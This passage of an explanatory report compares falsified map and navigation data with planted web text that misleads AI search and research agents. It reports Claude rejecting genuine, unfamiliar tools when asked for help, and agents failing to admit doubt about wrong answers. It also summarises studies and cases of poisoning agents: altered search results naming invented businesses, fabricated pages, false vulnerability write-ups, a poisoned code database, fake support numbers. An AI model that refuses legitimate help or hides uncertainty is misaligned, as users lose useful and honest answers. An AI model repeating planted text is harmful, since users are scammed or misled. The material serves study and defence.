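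Many of those who deleted the sites probably believed they were protecting their country. Graham Fitzpatrick of the Data Working Group told one of them that OSM follows the principle "if it exists, it can be mapped", and that the group would treat such removals as vandalism. A volunteer in *How is your community responding to the removal of security facilities* thought the vandals would soon give up, because deleting a site took them far more effort than restoring it took him. Restoring was easier because most of the deletions were made by hand. In Israel, where the vandals used scripts, volunteers needed weeks to repair the map.

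A correction made only in a copy of OSM may be lost when the copy is updated. In May 2026 The Asia Business Daily's *Korea's security facilities exposed on China's top map platform* reported that Chinese map services, which use OSM data, were showing the presidential office and military bases. Korean officials had sometimes managed to get sites hidden on the Chinese maps through partner companies, but the sites reappeared after a while. The article gives no reason, but the map services probably took a fresh copy of OSM, which overwrote the change.

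The latest cases concern surveillance cameras that read number plates. Volunteers in the United States record them in OSM, and the DeFlock project displays them. In August 2026 Frederik Ramm, a member of the Data Working Group, banned a user for ten years for adding fictional cameras arranged to spell offensive words (*DeFlockerBlocker2026 blocked by woodpeck*). He had dealt with a similar-looking case in the spring, when a user added hundreds of cameras in one small neighbourhood. He removed them but suspected a fault in the app, so he blocked the account for only a day.

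### People, the map or machines

Most of these attacks targeted people or the map itself. The New York names and the words spelled out in cameras were insults aimed at human readers. The edits in Israel and the removal of Russian names were political, although one commenter on snoozingnewt's diary thought the vandals also wanted to disrupt services that rely on OSM. The South Korean deletions were meant to keep information from foreign spies.

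The Pokémon Go edits are the clearest case of targeting a machine, since the players wanted the game's software to act on a false map. The edits by Google's contractors may be another case. A reversed one-way street is hard to notice on a map, but navigation software would send drivers the wrong way along it. Nobody has established what the two men intended, or whether any driver was affected.

Map vandalism intended as an insult can also mislead software by accident. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, an app connected to DeFlock plans routes that avoid the cameras on the map. Until moderators removed the invented cameras that spelled out the insult, the app could have sent drivers on detours around them.

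The known cases are the ones somebody noticed, and most of these vandals wanted attention. Volunteers respond within hours when someone deletes Tel Aviv or writes an obscenity across a neighbourhood. A wrong speed limit on a rural road might go unnoticed for much longer, whether or not it was a mistake, so the record covers obvious vandalism better than subtle falsification.

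## Planted text and the AI agents that search the web

A false edit to OSM doesn't affect a service until the service next copies the map, but false text on a web page can reach an AI agent's users as soon as a search engine indexes it. The agent may repeat the claim in a report, where citations make it look well researched.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first posted in May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how often this could happen.

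### Why many searches lead to the same few pages

A deep-research agent seems hard to mislead with a single page because it searches widely. The Cornell team tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which retrieved about 28, 13 and 6 different pages per question. Each system writes its own search queries, which change from run to run, so outsiders cannot predict them.

The results still overlap because every query goes to the same search engine, which ranks the same popular pages highly for many phrasings. An agent helping someone cancel an internet contract might search for the procedure, the fees and the customer service number. These queries have few words in common, but one long Reddit thread in which customers describe their cancellations could match all three.

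To measure the overlap, the team used 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling Amazon Prime, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and cryptocurrency. They counted pages from eight platforms as user-generated content. These made up 17% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% for STORM and 23% for OmniThink. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-generated pages, while Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied 6% to 9%.

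This weakness is more serious because the systems often retrieve the same pages for different questions. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one public page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about which of two vacuum cleaners was better.

Some of the overlap comes from the test's design. A language model wrote most of the questions by rewording a smaller set, and 11 versions of one question should lead to similar pages. But real users also ask the same thing in different words, so the test is not unrealistic.

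The overlap varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 recurring public pages on cancelling the American internet service Xfinity, but only one on weight-loss supplements. The researchers suggest that other kinds of site, such as those of health authorities, dominate the results for supplements.

Asking a second agent would not necessarily help. Of the 181 pages that recurred for STORM or Co-STORM, 37 recurred for both. All three systems got their results from Google through the same interface, so one altered page could cause errors in several agents.

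### The simulated attack

The Cornell team placed a program between each agent and the search engine, and posted nothing online. Whenever a chosen page appeared in the results, the program added a short passage recommending a product, restaurant or service that does not exist. Otherwise, the agent received ordinary results. In the main test, the chosen page was the public page each system had retrieved most often for that topic.

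For the invented name to appear in a report, the altered page had to reach the agent, and the agent then had to use it. The name never appeared in any other way, so:

share of all runs naming it = share of runs the page reached × share of those runs naming it

For Co-STORM this is 60.6% × 50.6%, or 30.7%. The results for all three systems were:

| System | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the invented entity (of those runs) | Report named it (of all runs) |
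|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

In the full results, 38% to 51% is the share of reports that named the invented entity, counting only runs in which the altered page reached the agent. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract instead gives 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cited the planted content, which most readers would take to mean up to half of all reports. Citation is a separate measure, because a report can cite the altered page without mentioning the invented entity.

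Even the lower range may be somewhat high for the full set of 176 questions. Several of the percentages do not match a whole number of runs out of 176 (60.6% would be 106.7 runs), so the attack runs probably left out some questions. If the omitted questions came from topics where no public page recurred, the averages cover only topics that were open to attack.

In an example from the paper, Co-STORM normally recommended well-known local restaurants when asked for the best Mexican food near Austin, Texas. With the altered page in its results, it still recommended real restaurants but added one that does not exist, citing the Reddit thread. A reader who recognised the other names would have had little reason to doubt the extra one.

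Results also differed by topic. When the altered page reached STORM, its reports always named the invented roadside assistance company but never the invented cryptocurrency. The researchers guess that language models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown towing firm. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so these comparisons are rough.

With three altered pages per topic instead of one, the share of all runs that named the invention rose to between 33% and 46%.

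In these tests the agents saw only the short extract shown with each search result, because Reddit blocks simple programs from downloading its pages. A sentence added to an extract is a large part of what the agent reads about that page, so the team also tested agents that received full Reddit threads from an archive. Planted text then made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the invention. The abstract describes this test as an attack on an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, but the detailed results are for three altered pages.

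### What the simulation leaves out

A real attacker would face obstacles absent from the simulation. Moderators would have to leave the text in place, and the search engine would have to index it. For an agent that reads only extracts, the engine would also have to include the planted sentence in the extract. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how long planted posts survive moderation or how search results change over time.

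They call their rates conservative because they did nothing to make the planted text stand out on the page. For the obstacles the text faces before it can be noticed, the rates are closer to an upper limit.

All the reports in the Cornell study came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old in 2026, so the study can't show whether a stronger model would discount an unknown name that only one page mentions.

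The team observed two commercial systems without attacking them, because an attack would have meant publishing false content where the public could find it. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated content 623 times among 5,157 citations, or 12.1%. It cited the same YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in its answers to 19 questions. OpenAI Deep Research cited user-generated content three times among 748 citations.

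Outsiders can see only what these products cite, so OpenAI's agent may have read public pages without listing them. Gemini's figure overstates how much a stranger could change. YouTube supplied about a third of its user-generated citations, and only the person who uploads a video controls its title and description, although anyone may be able to comment. The figures show that Gemini's agent relies on public pages much as the open systems do, but not how often an attack on it would succeed.

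### A supplement that does not exist

Zhang and colleagues added an experiment after Reddit moderators reported that companies were trying to influence chatbots through supplement forums. They took 460 questions from Reddit posts about compounds with little or no evidence that they work, and put them to Co-STORM. They then simulated planted text promoting an invented compound.

The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports named the compound. That is 10% of all the questions and 46% of those where the text reached the agent. Since the questions came from Reddit, searches for them probably favoured Reddit pages.

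The paper describes these 46 reports as recommending the compound, but the test counted mentions of its name. The paper's example report says only that some users had switched to the compound with better results. That is weaker than a recommendation, though someone unhappy with another supplement might well act on it.

### Models differ in what they endorse

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's vulnerability to fabricated web pages depends on its model. They ran the same agent with 13 different models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A mock search engine returned stored real results, with one to three replaced by fabricated pages. An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer recommended the product or service that the fabricated pages promoted.

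The average attack success rate was 13.4%. None of the 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, while 31.4% of those on Gemini 3 Flash did. Smaller, cheaper models were usually misled more often than larger ones from the same company. Chen and colleagues warn that if cheaper models are easier to mislead and users cannot tell, people who pay less will get less protection without knowing it.

The fabricated pages always appeared in the results, so the fair comparison is with the Cornell team's 38% to 51% for runs that the altered page reached, not its lower rates for all runs. The two studies also measured different things, since a report can name a product without recommending it.

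Searching more did not make an agent safer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged almost five searches per question and endorsed the fabricated product in 9.1% of attacks. GPT-5.4-mini averaged between one and two searches and endorsed it in 0.8%, probably because it relied more on what it had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched about twice and often noted that some results looked coordinated.

Text hidden in a page's code almost never worked. Fabricated pages that posed as ordinary evidence worked much more often, especially when several seemed to support one another. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one fabricated source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Three copies of a single source did no better than one. The model was therefore treating agreement between sources as evidence, as Waze did with fake drivers. In both cases, one party had produced the agreement.

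An attack could also fail by this measure and still affect the answer. In the most effective kind of attack, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product had moved substantially towards the attacker's aim.

The models ranked differently in a smaller experiment. The team asked them which "skill", an add-on that gives an AI assistant a new ability, a user should install for tasks such as payroll or travel booking. The search results promoted skills that did not exist. In 18 cases across three assistants, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake 17 times and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted it 16 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly every attack in the main test, so a model's record on one kind of question is a poor predictor of its record on another. Training can also provide little information about new add-ons.

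Claude's caution also kept it from helping when the search results were genuine. The team asked it ten such questions, and it gave no useful answer to any of them. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw, a real assistant, or its add-ons. An agent that rejects everything unfamiliar will avoid planted products, but it will also fail to tell its user about real ones.

GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether each answer, including its own, endorsed the product. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of these judgments with another company's model, which agreed every time.

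### False write-ups and the agents that test software

Companies increasingly use AI agents to look for security flaws in software, and these agents consult public write-ups that explain how flaws work. For *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) created false write-ups and gave them to agents in a private test setting. An agent that relied on one might dismiss a real flaw as harmless or waste time on a flaw that did not exist.

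The team tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 real flaws. The agent rejected the false claims about three famous, well-documented flaws, but accepted the false claims about seven that became public after the model's training every time. The remaining flaw, in the database software Redis, was also recent. An earlier Claude model had accepted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 rejected the claim using specific knowledge of how Redis works.

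Park and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can check a claim against. It can reject a claim that conflicts with source code it can see. It may also reject one that conflicts with what it learned in training, and newer models know more. But if a claim is about the behaviour of an outside component that the agent cannot observe, the agent has nothing to check it against and usually believes the write-up.

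The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Park and colleagues assigned the real flaws to these categories partly according to whether the agent had accepted the claim, so it is no surprise that agents nearly always accept claims in the last category. Sorting the claims before running the agents would be a firmer test.

The team also tested models from three companies on practice puzzles from hacking competitions. No correct write-up competed with the false one, and the models accepted the false one in all 23 cases. The tests did not measure how often a false write-up would be the only source on a subject on the open web, where someone else may have published a correct account.

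Telling the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it could not helped considerably. In five puzzles where it had always accepted the false claim, it then accepted it rarely or never. But the agent could fall back on the puzzle's source code. When an agent has no other evidence, the instruction can make it more cautious but cannot give it the right answer.

### A poisoned database

A knowledge graph is a database that stores things and the links between them. Software companies use them to record how the parts of a program connect, and AI agents query them to answer questions about code. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) added false entries to a working graph with about 42 million entries and removed the false ones afterwards.

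In the main experiment, three false entries described a safety check that did not exist. The team asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the program was protected against a common type of attack, and ran 30 trials with each. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model consulted the data and accepted that the protection existed.

Six of those answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, came with reservations. The researchers counted them as acceptance because the model still concluded that the risk appeared to be dealt with. A strict count would be 263 out of 269.

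Much of this result depends on how the team put the question, which called for a yes or no. When the researchers instead asked three of the models to analyse the program's security in general, the models hedged more, and acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. Clumsy forgeries fooled none of the three, and models mostly refused to recommend obviously unsafe code, whatever the database contained.

The agents also had only one source to consult. A person limited to the same database would probably have reached the same conclusion, so the 100% reflects the agents' dependence on the graph more than poor reasoning. The attack is also harder to carry out than one on a web page, because it requires permission to change the database. Many agents connect through a shared account that has this permission, according to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, and giving such accounts read-only access would close that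 route.

One model, GPT-5.1, rejected the false information when it appeared in the user's message but accepted it in every trial when it came from the database tool. So the way information arrives affects whether at least some models accept it.

### Fake support numbers

Researchers can count every run of an experiment, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many answers chatbots give on a subject or how many of those repeat planted text. Evidence from the real world therefore consists mainly of individual examples and of attempts whose effect is unknown.

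The best-documented fraud concerns customer service numbers. Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, found that scammers were posting false phone numbers for well-known companies where AI systems would pick them up, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). People who asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI search about a flight cancellation could receive one of these numbers. Callers would reach a professional-sounding call centre that offered to help and charged far more than the official price.

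The researchers' detection system found active campaigns against 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appeared every day, some of them on government and university websites. Archived copies could keep supplying the number after a post was deleted, much as Mapbox's customers kept showing vandalised names that OSM had already corrected.

The figure of 374 counts the brands that scammers imitated, not how often a chatbot gave out a false phone number or how many people paid, and it rests on the researchers' own account. But the AI security company Aurascape has separately reported scam phone numbers in answers from Perplexity, an AI search service, and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo. Since two teams found the same fraud, it is fairly certain that it happens. Con artists had already done the same to ordinary Google searches for years.

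The Israeli researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for the programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

Answers do vary, and in the Cornell experiments most runs did not name the invented product even with the altered page in place. But a false number that appears in one answer out of five would still reach many people, so one failed attempt to reproduce it is weak evidence that the problem is absent. Asking the question many times and reporting how often the false answer appears, as the experiments did, would answer OpenAI's objection.

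### Risky shops

The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands and whether the brands had regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers or used the names of defunct ones, while others sold knock-offs.

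Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user. If Podqi asked each of the three chatbots the same number of questions, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one.

These percentages may include fake shops that were built to deceive human shoppers and that the chatbot found in an ordinary search, so they don't measure how often poisoning occurs. The shopper loses money either way, but the choice of defence depends on the cause. The questions also focused on situations where fake shops are likely to turn up, and those about smaller brands and regional websites produced more risky answers. The rates for everyday shopping questions are therefore probably lower.

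### An eating champion and a false death

Some people have planted false claims to prove that it can be done. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a title he had invented. According to Futurism, this took only one blog post.

This shows that one page can be enough to mislead a chatbot, at least when nobody else has written about the subject. No newspaper had ever reported whether this journalist was a champion eater, so the chatbot had no second source. It would be much harder to mislead a chatbot about who won a football World Cup.

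Organised groups also plant false text. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted false reports that President Trump had died of rabies in June. For some time, when people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead, its AI summary said he was. The answer now appears to have been corrected.

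The planted posts may have been the most direct match for the question of whether the president had died. Thousands of articles implied the opposite, but newspapers rarely publish articles stating that someone has not died. False claims may therefore succeed on a neglected question even when the subject is an American president, who receives more coverage than almost anyone else.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire. Reddit also said that recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Spam filters would not necessarily stop posts like these, which human readers see as jokes and which become false reports only when an AI system treats them as fact.

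### Companies posing as customers

Commercial motives are probably more common. In late May 2026, moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, PPC Land (2026) reports. They said companies selling these products had been covertly posting in the forum to influence chatbots' answers, according to 404 Media. Zhang and colleagues connect the decision with publicity about their own paper, but the moderators cited the covert posting as their reason.

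Their ban, like OSM's limit on new accounts, also stops honest people from contributing. The ban is good evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots, because moderators see the posts arrive, but weaker evidence that they are succeeding, because moderators cannot see what chatbots tell their users. 404 Media reported in its coverage of the Cornell study that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have both noticed a flood of promotional content.

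Marketers call this practice "AI-engine optimisation" or "generative engine optimisation", after the older business of helping websites rank well in search results. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told AdNews that poisoning and a brand campaign may be the same activity seen from different perspectives. A usable distinction is whether the company writes under its own name, as it does when it improves its own website. Posing as a satisfied customer falsifies who is speaking, even if everything the company writes about the product is true.

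### Deliberate influence or thin coverage

Governments have an interest in chatbots' answers too. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has described a Russian propaganda network called "Pravda". In 2025 NewsGuard argued that such sites were shaping what chatbots tell their users. A reply in the Harvard Misinformation Review that year suggested instead that chatbots cite these sites mainly when little else exists on the subject.

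Both sides agree that chatbots sometimes cite the sites, but they disagree about how much this reveals. If the network has a broad influence, its claims should also appear in answers to ordinary questions on topics with plenty of reliable reporting, such as the war in Ukraine. If thin coverage explains the citations, the claims should appear mostly in answers to obscure questions that few others have written about.

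The choice of test questions therefore has a large effect on how often an audit finds citations of propaganda. An auditor who asks about specific false stories will find more than an ordinary user would, because reliable outlets may never have covered those stories. Testing with everyday questions is also valid, but the rate from one set of questions is a poor guide to the rate from the other.

The 2026 experiments give some support to the thin-coverage side. In Park and colleagues' experiments, agents rejected false claims about famous security flaws but accepted false claims about new ones. The BBC journalist's title also fits this pattern.

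Thin coverage and deliberate influence can work together, however. A newly invented story has no competing coverage at first, because only its inventor has published it. Reliable outlets will cover it only if they notice it and think it worth refuting. An attacker therefore only needs to write about something that good reporters have ignored, and doesn't have to outweigh their reporting.

Wide coverage does not protect every kind of question either. Many genuine pages discuss Mexican restaurants in Austin, yet Co-STORM added an invented one to its list. Adding a restaurant does not contradict existing pages the way denying a famous event would. Requests for recommendations are therefore probably more exposed than questions of fact, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

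An Israeli-funded website posing as an American think tank published about a hundred "reports", totaling more than half a million words, within nine days. The Guardian described the site's aim as priming chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026). Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

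The money and the volume are evidence of intent, but they do not show that any chatbot's answers changed. Researchers could test for a change by asking chatbots the same questions, some on well-covered subjects and some on obscure ones, before and after such a site appears. A change only in the answers on obscure subjects would favour the thin-coverage explanation, while a change in both would mean that the site's influence was not limited to thinly covered subjects.

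## Which lessons from maps and navigation carry over to AI agents

Navigators and mapmakers have dealt with false shared data for years, and people who build AI agents could learn from them. How much they can learn depends on how closely the text agents read resembles the data that ships, aircraft and drivers use.

| | Satellite positions | Live traffic maps | OSM | Web text that agents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
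| Who can write | Anyone whose transmitter overpowers the satellites nearby | Anyone running the app | Any registered user | Anyone with a website or an account |
| What proves origin | Nothing, on most civil signals | An account, which may not belong to a real driver | An account name and a full edit history | Usually just a username or web address |
| Physical limits | Strong: ships and aircraft cannot jump | Weak: a slow car is always possible | Weak: a wrong street name is always possible | None for most claims |
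| How fast people find errors | At once if the position jumps, but some crews never notice | Minutes for a false report, up to a day for a false closure | Hours for obvious vandalism, unknown for subtle changes | Hours to more than ten years |
| Who is harmed | Crews and passengers, often near a conflict | Drivers, and residents along the detour | Users of every service that copied the error | Whoever asked the question |
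| Fallback | Inertial units, ground beacons, radar, a controller | Past traffic patterns, the driver's own eyes | The previous version of the object | The model's training, or another search |

Web text is closest to OSM, since an ordinary account is often enough to change either. The case in the table that took longest to discover was on Wikipedia, which records every edit, as OSM does. Zhang and colleagues note that one editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of false articles on Russian history, and nobody exposed them for more than ten years. An edit history helps only if someone looks at it, and an agent that receives a page as plain text does not see the history.

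### Readers of one source fail together

In the typical spoofing zone that Raymaker and colleagues found, 72% of the affected ships showed the same pattern of false movement. The ships had different owners, flags and equipment, but they all relied on the same signals.

Agents built on different models can also fail together, according to *DRNoise* (2026), a test of 100 research tasks based on invented business records. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No document gives the answer, but an agent can work it out from the records in two separate ways. The researchers then ran each task again with one more document, in this case an ordinary-looking summary that named the wrong supplier.

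With the false document, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%. The four models that did well without the false document repeated its answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had previously solved. At these rates, most of the tasks that misled one model must have misled the others too. The experiment's design favours the false document because no other document answers the question directly. Agents would probably do better on a subject where a reliable page also gives a plain answer.

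The parallel is weaker on the open web. Every ship within range receives the same counterfeit signal, but each agent runs its own searches. In the Cornell study, different systems' search results overlapped only partly. Of the 184 public pages that recurred in STORM's or OmniThink's results, only 23 recurred in both.

The invented name appeared in 31% of Co-STORM's runs and 37% of STORM's. Both systems would name it about 11% of the time if they failed independently, and 31% of the time if they failed on the same questions. The real figure is probably in between, but it can't be determined from the study because the team chose the altered page separately for each system. A second agent that searches separately therefore offers some protection, but probably less than it would if the two failed independently.

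### Readers can be harmed without being the target

Most of the airliners and ships that received false positions were bystanders to military operations. Users of AI agents can be bystanders too. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old Reddit joke, which can't have been aimed at AI Overviews because it was written before the product existed.

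In a more recent case, scientists published material about "bixonimania", a disease they had made up, to see whether AI systems would recognise it as fake. Chatbots described it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Three researchers at a medical institute in India also cited the fake papers as genuine in the journal Cureus, which later retracted their article, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

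Bystander ships are at risk because of where they are, and their captains can sometimes avoid the area, while chatbot users are at risk because of what they ask and have no warning map to consult. The parallel applies best to jokes, hoaxes and political stunts. It doesn't cover scammers who post false support numbers, because they do want to reach chatbot users. Even so, it suggests that being an unlikely target gives an agent's user little protection.

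### A correction arrives late in the copies

Services that had copied vandalised OSM data kept showing it after volunteers repaired the original. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI search has the same problem.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published 27 articles and queried ten AI search platforms every day for 15 days. They deleted all the articles after the eleventh day. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited deleted articles about an invented concept on each of the last four days, and several other platforms occasionally cited deleted pages. The experiment ended too soon to show how long the citations would continue.

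*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that a search service can answer from an old version of a page even when it has just visited the corrected one. The researchers changed a page or repaired a faulty one, then asked follow-up questions about it. OpenAI's search answered from the old version about 60% of the time. xAI's did so in 2% of the follow-ups about repaired pages, and Anthropic's never did. The researchers' server received one request from OpenAI about three seconds after each question, whether the answer was old or new. The researchers suggest that the search tool reads a stored copy while the request refreshes that copy for later use.

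If that is right, a site owner could see the request in the server logs and wrongly conclude that the user got the corrected text. The Anthropic results also show that the delay is a design choice, at least for pages the service fetches while answering. The parallel therefore holds, but more strongly for some providers than for others.

### Movement has physical limits, but recommendations do not

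Navigation and AI agents differ most clearly in how false data can be detected. In the Georgia Tech study, 52% of the suspicious episodes involved ships straying too far from their predicted course, 45% involved impossible speeds, and only 3% involved a position on land. Nearly all the evidence therefore came from limits on how ships can move.

A web page can recommend a nonexistent restaurant without contradicting any physical law. A diner could find out that the restaurant doesn't exist by going there, but an agent would normally have to consult another web page. Some written claims are easier to test, such as those about a program whose source code the agent can see.

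Navigation data is easier to check against physical limits than the data AI agents rely on, but the difference is one of degree. Physical limits rule out large falsehoods about moving objects but do little against small ones, and traffic maps and OpenStreetMap were already hard to check against them.

### A position has one true value, but many questions do not

A ship is in only one place at a time, so if two instruments give positions 20 km apart, at least one is wrong. Two web pages, however, can disagree without either being wrong.

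*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses an existing classification of disagreements between search results. Some results may be outdated or false, while in other cases the answer depends on opinion or on circumstances, such as which city the question is about. Only outdated or false results give an agent a reason to reject a source, so an agent can mistake an invented restaurant for one more opinion about where to eat.

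An agent that meets this kind of conflict could ask the user what they need. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested agents on contradictions in a user's stored personal information that the agents could not resolve alone. Asking for clarification was the weakest of the five skills scored. The test did not use web pages, so the result is only suggestive for web search.

Some questions put to agents have one true answer, such as what an airline's customer service number is or whether a president is alive. The lessons from navigation should carry over better to these than to questions with no single answer, because any disagreement between sources means at least one is wrong or out of date. This is an inference, as no study cited here directly compares the two kinds of question.

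### What agents do when sources conflict

Crews who lose confidence in GPS can turn to other instruments or ask a controller for headings, though they don't always know which systems a false signal affects.

An agent's nearest equivalents are to search further or to tell the user that it is unsure. Experiments suggest that agents often do neither.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of the first set of search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page requests, but it averaged only 6.61 rounds with the false article, up from 6.45 without it. All six models tested remained highly confident in their answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable, though the sample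 was small. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents give too much weight to the top result, but they did not test other positions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a misleading document's rank had little influence on whether deep-research agents adopted its conclusion. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so it is unclear how much ranking matters. In *DRNoise*, agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less, and some had already retrieved the records that disproved it.

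An agent may notice a conflict and still not tell the user. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested agents on questions where the underlying model held a confident but wrong belief. It measured whether each agent noticed a conflict, followed it up, and admitted any remaining doubt. Claude Code was good at noticing conflicts, but on one set of multi-step questions it admitted uncertainty in only 13.9% of its wrong answers, and an agent running GPT-5 did so in 1.6%.

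A short instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised both figures to about 61%. GPT-5's accuracy on these questions fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The agents could therefore express doubt but seldom did unless told to. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary scoring discourages it by giving no credit for admitting doubt, while a guess may be right.

A written rule is not enough either. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told customer service agents to check that a customer's email address, name and postcode matched before revealing any account details. In the tests, the email address belonged to a real customer but the name did not match. The best of nine models, Claude Haiku 4.5, handled 73% of these cases correctly, and the worst handled 12%. An agent that handles one kind of conflict well may also fail badly at another. Gemini 3 Flash did best at spotting out-of-date contact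 records, with 80%, but scored 7% when a user's request rested on a false fact.

### Different ways in

Someone could object that the comparison is too loose to be useful. A spoofer needs a transmitter near the victim, and the false signal stops when the transmitter does, whereas a person can edit a web page from anywhere and the text stays until somebody removes it. Web text can also contain instructions that an agent may follow, while a satellite position contains no instructions for a ship's computer.

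The objection rules out some conclusions. We can't estimate the share of AI answers that contain planted text from the share of ships that receive false positions. Defences at the point of entry don't transfer directly either, because a satellite receiver needs to recognise only a few known broadcasters, while an agent reads pages by millions of authors it has never encountered.

The three parallels concern what happens after false data has entered a shared source. However the data got in, readers of the source can fail together, bystanders can be harmed, and copies can outlast a correction. OpenStreetMap supports this because its false data comes in through ordinary accounts, as much web text does, and its errors also spread through copies. The parallels would still hold without the radio cases, although there would be less evidence of harm to bystanders.

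### Agents that use maps

Evidence is scarcest where the two subjects meet, when an AI agent plans a journey or answers a question from map data. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, September 2026), a review of language models in mapping, found no research specific to spatial data comparable to the general work on models' robustness and invented facts. The review drew on 52 sources, covered literature up to January 2026 and did not claim to be exhaustive, so such studies may exist.

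In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, described walking routes from OpenStreetMap maps and got the route wrong in all of about 25 trials. The maps were accurate, so the errors came from the model, and current models may do much better.

One proposed remedy is to make the model query the map through a tool instead of describing places from memory. This should reduce invented roads, but it would do nothing about a false road already in the map. It could make the error more convincing if models trust a map tool as readily as GPT-5.1 trusted a poisoned code database. Researchers could test this by giving an agent two copies of the same map, one with a false road closure, and comparing the routes it recommends.

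## Proving where data came from

An agent that finds a false road closure in its map data can't tell from the entry alone that the road is open, but it may be able to check who made the entry. Provenance is evidence of who produced a piece of data and whether anyone has altered it since. Its strongest form is a digital signature.

### What a digital signature proves

To sign data, an organisation creates a pair of linked numbers called keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software reduces the data to a short digest, which changes completely if even one character of the data changes, and combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then check the data and its signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed exactly that data, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key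 from the public one.

A signature check is reliable only if the public key belongs to the claimed source, since an impostor could publish a key under someone else's name. Organisations therefore use certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular owner. Whoever signs a certificate needs a certificate too, so the chain has to end at a root that the checking device trusts from the start.

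### How Galileo signs its messages

Galileo was the first satellite navigation system to authenticate its civil signals, according to *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time to First Authenticated Fix* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver confirm that orbit and clock data came from Galileo and that nobody has changed them. OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, after more than three years of public testing.

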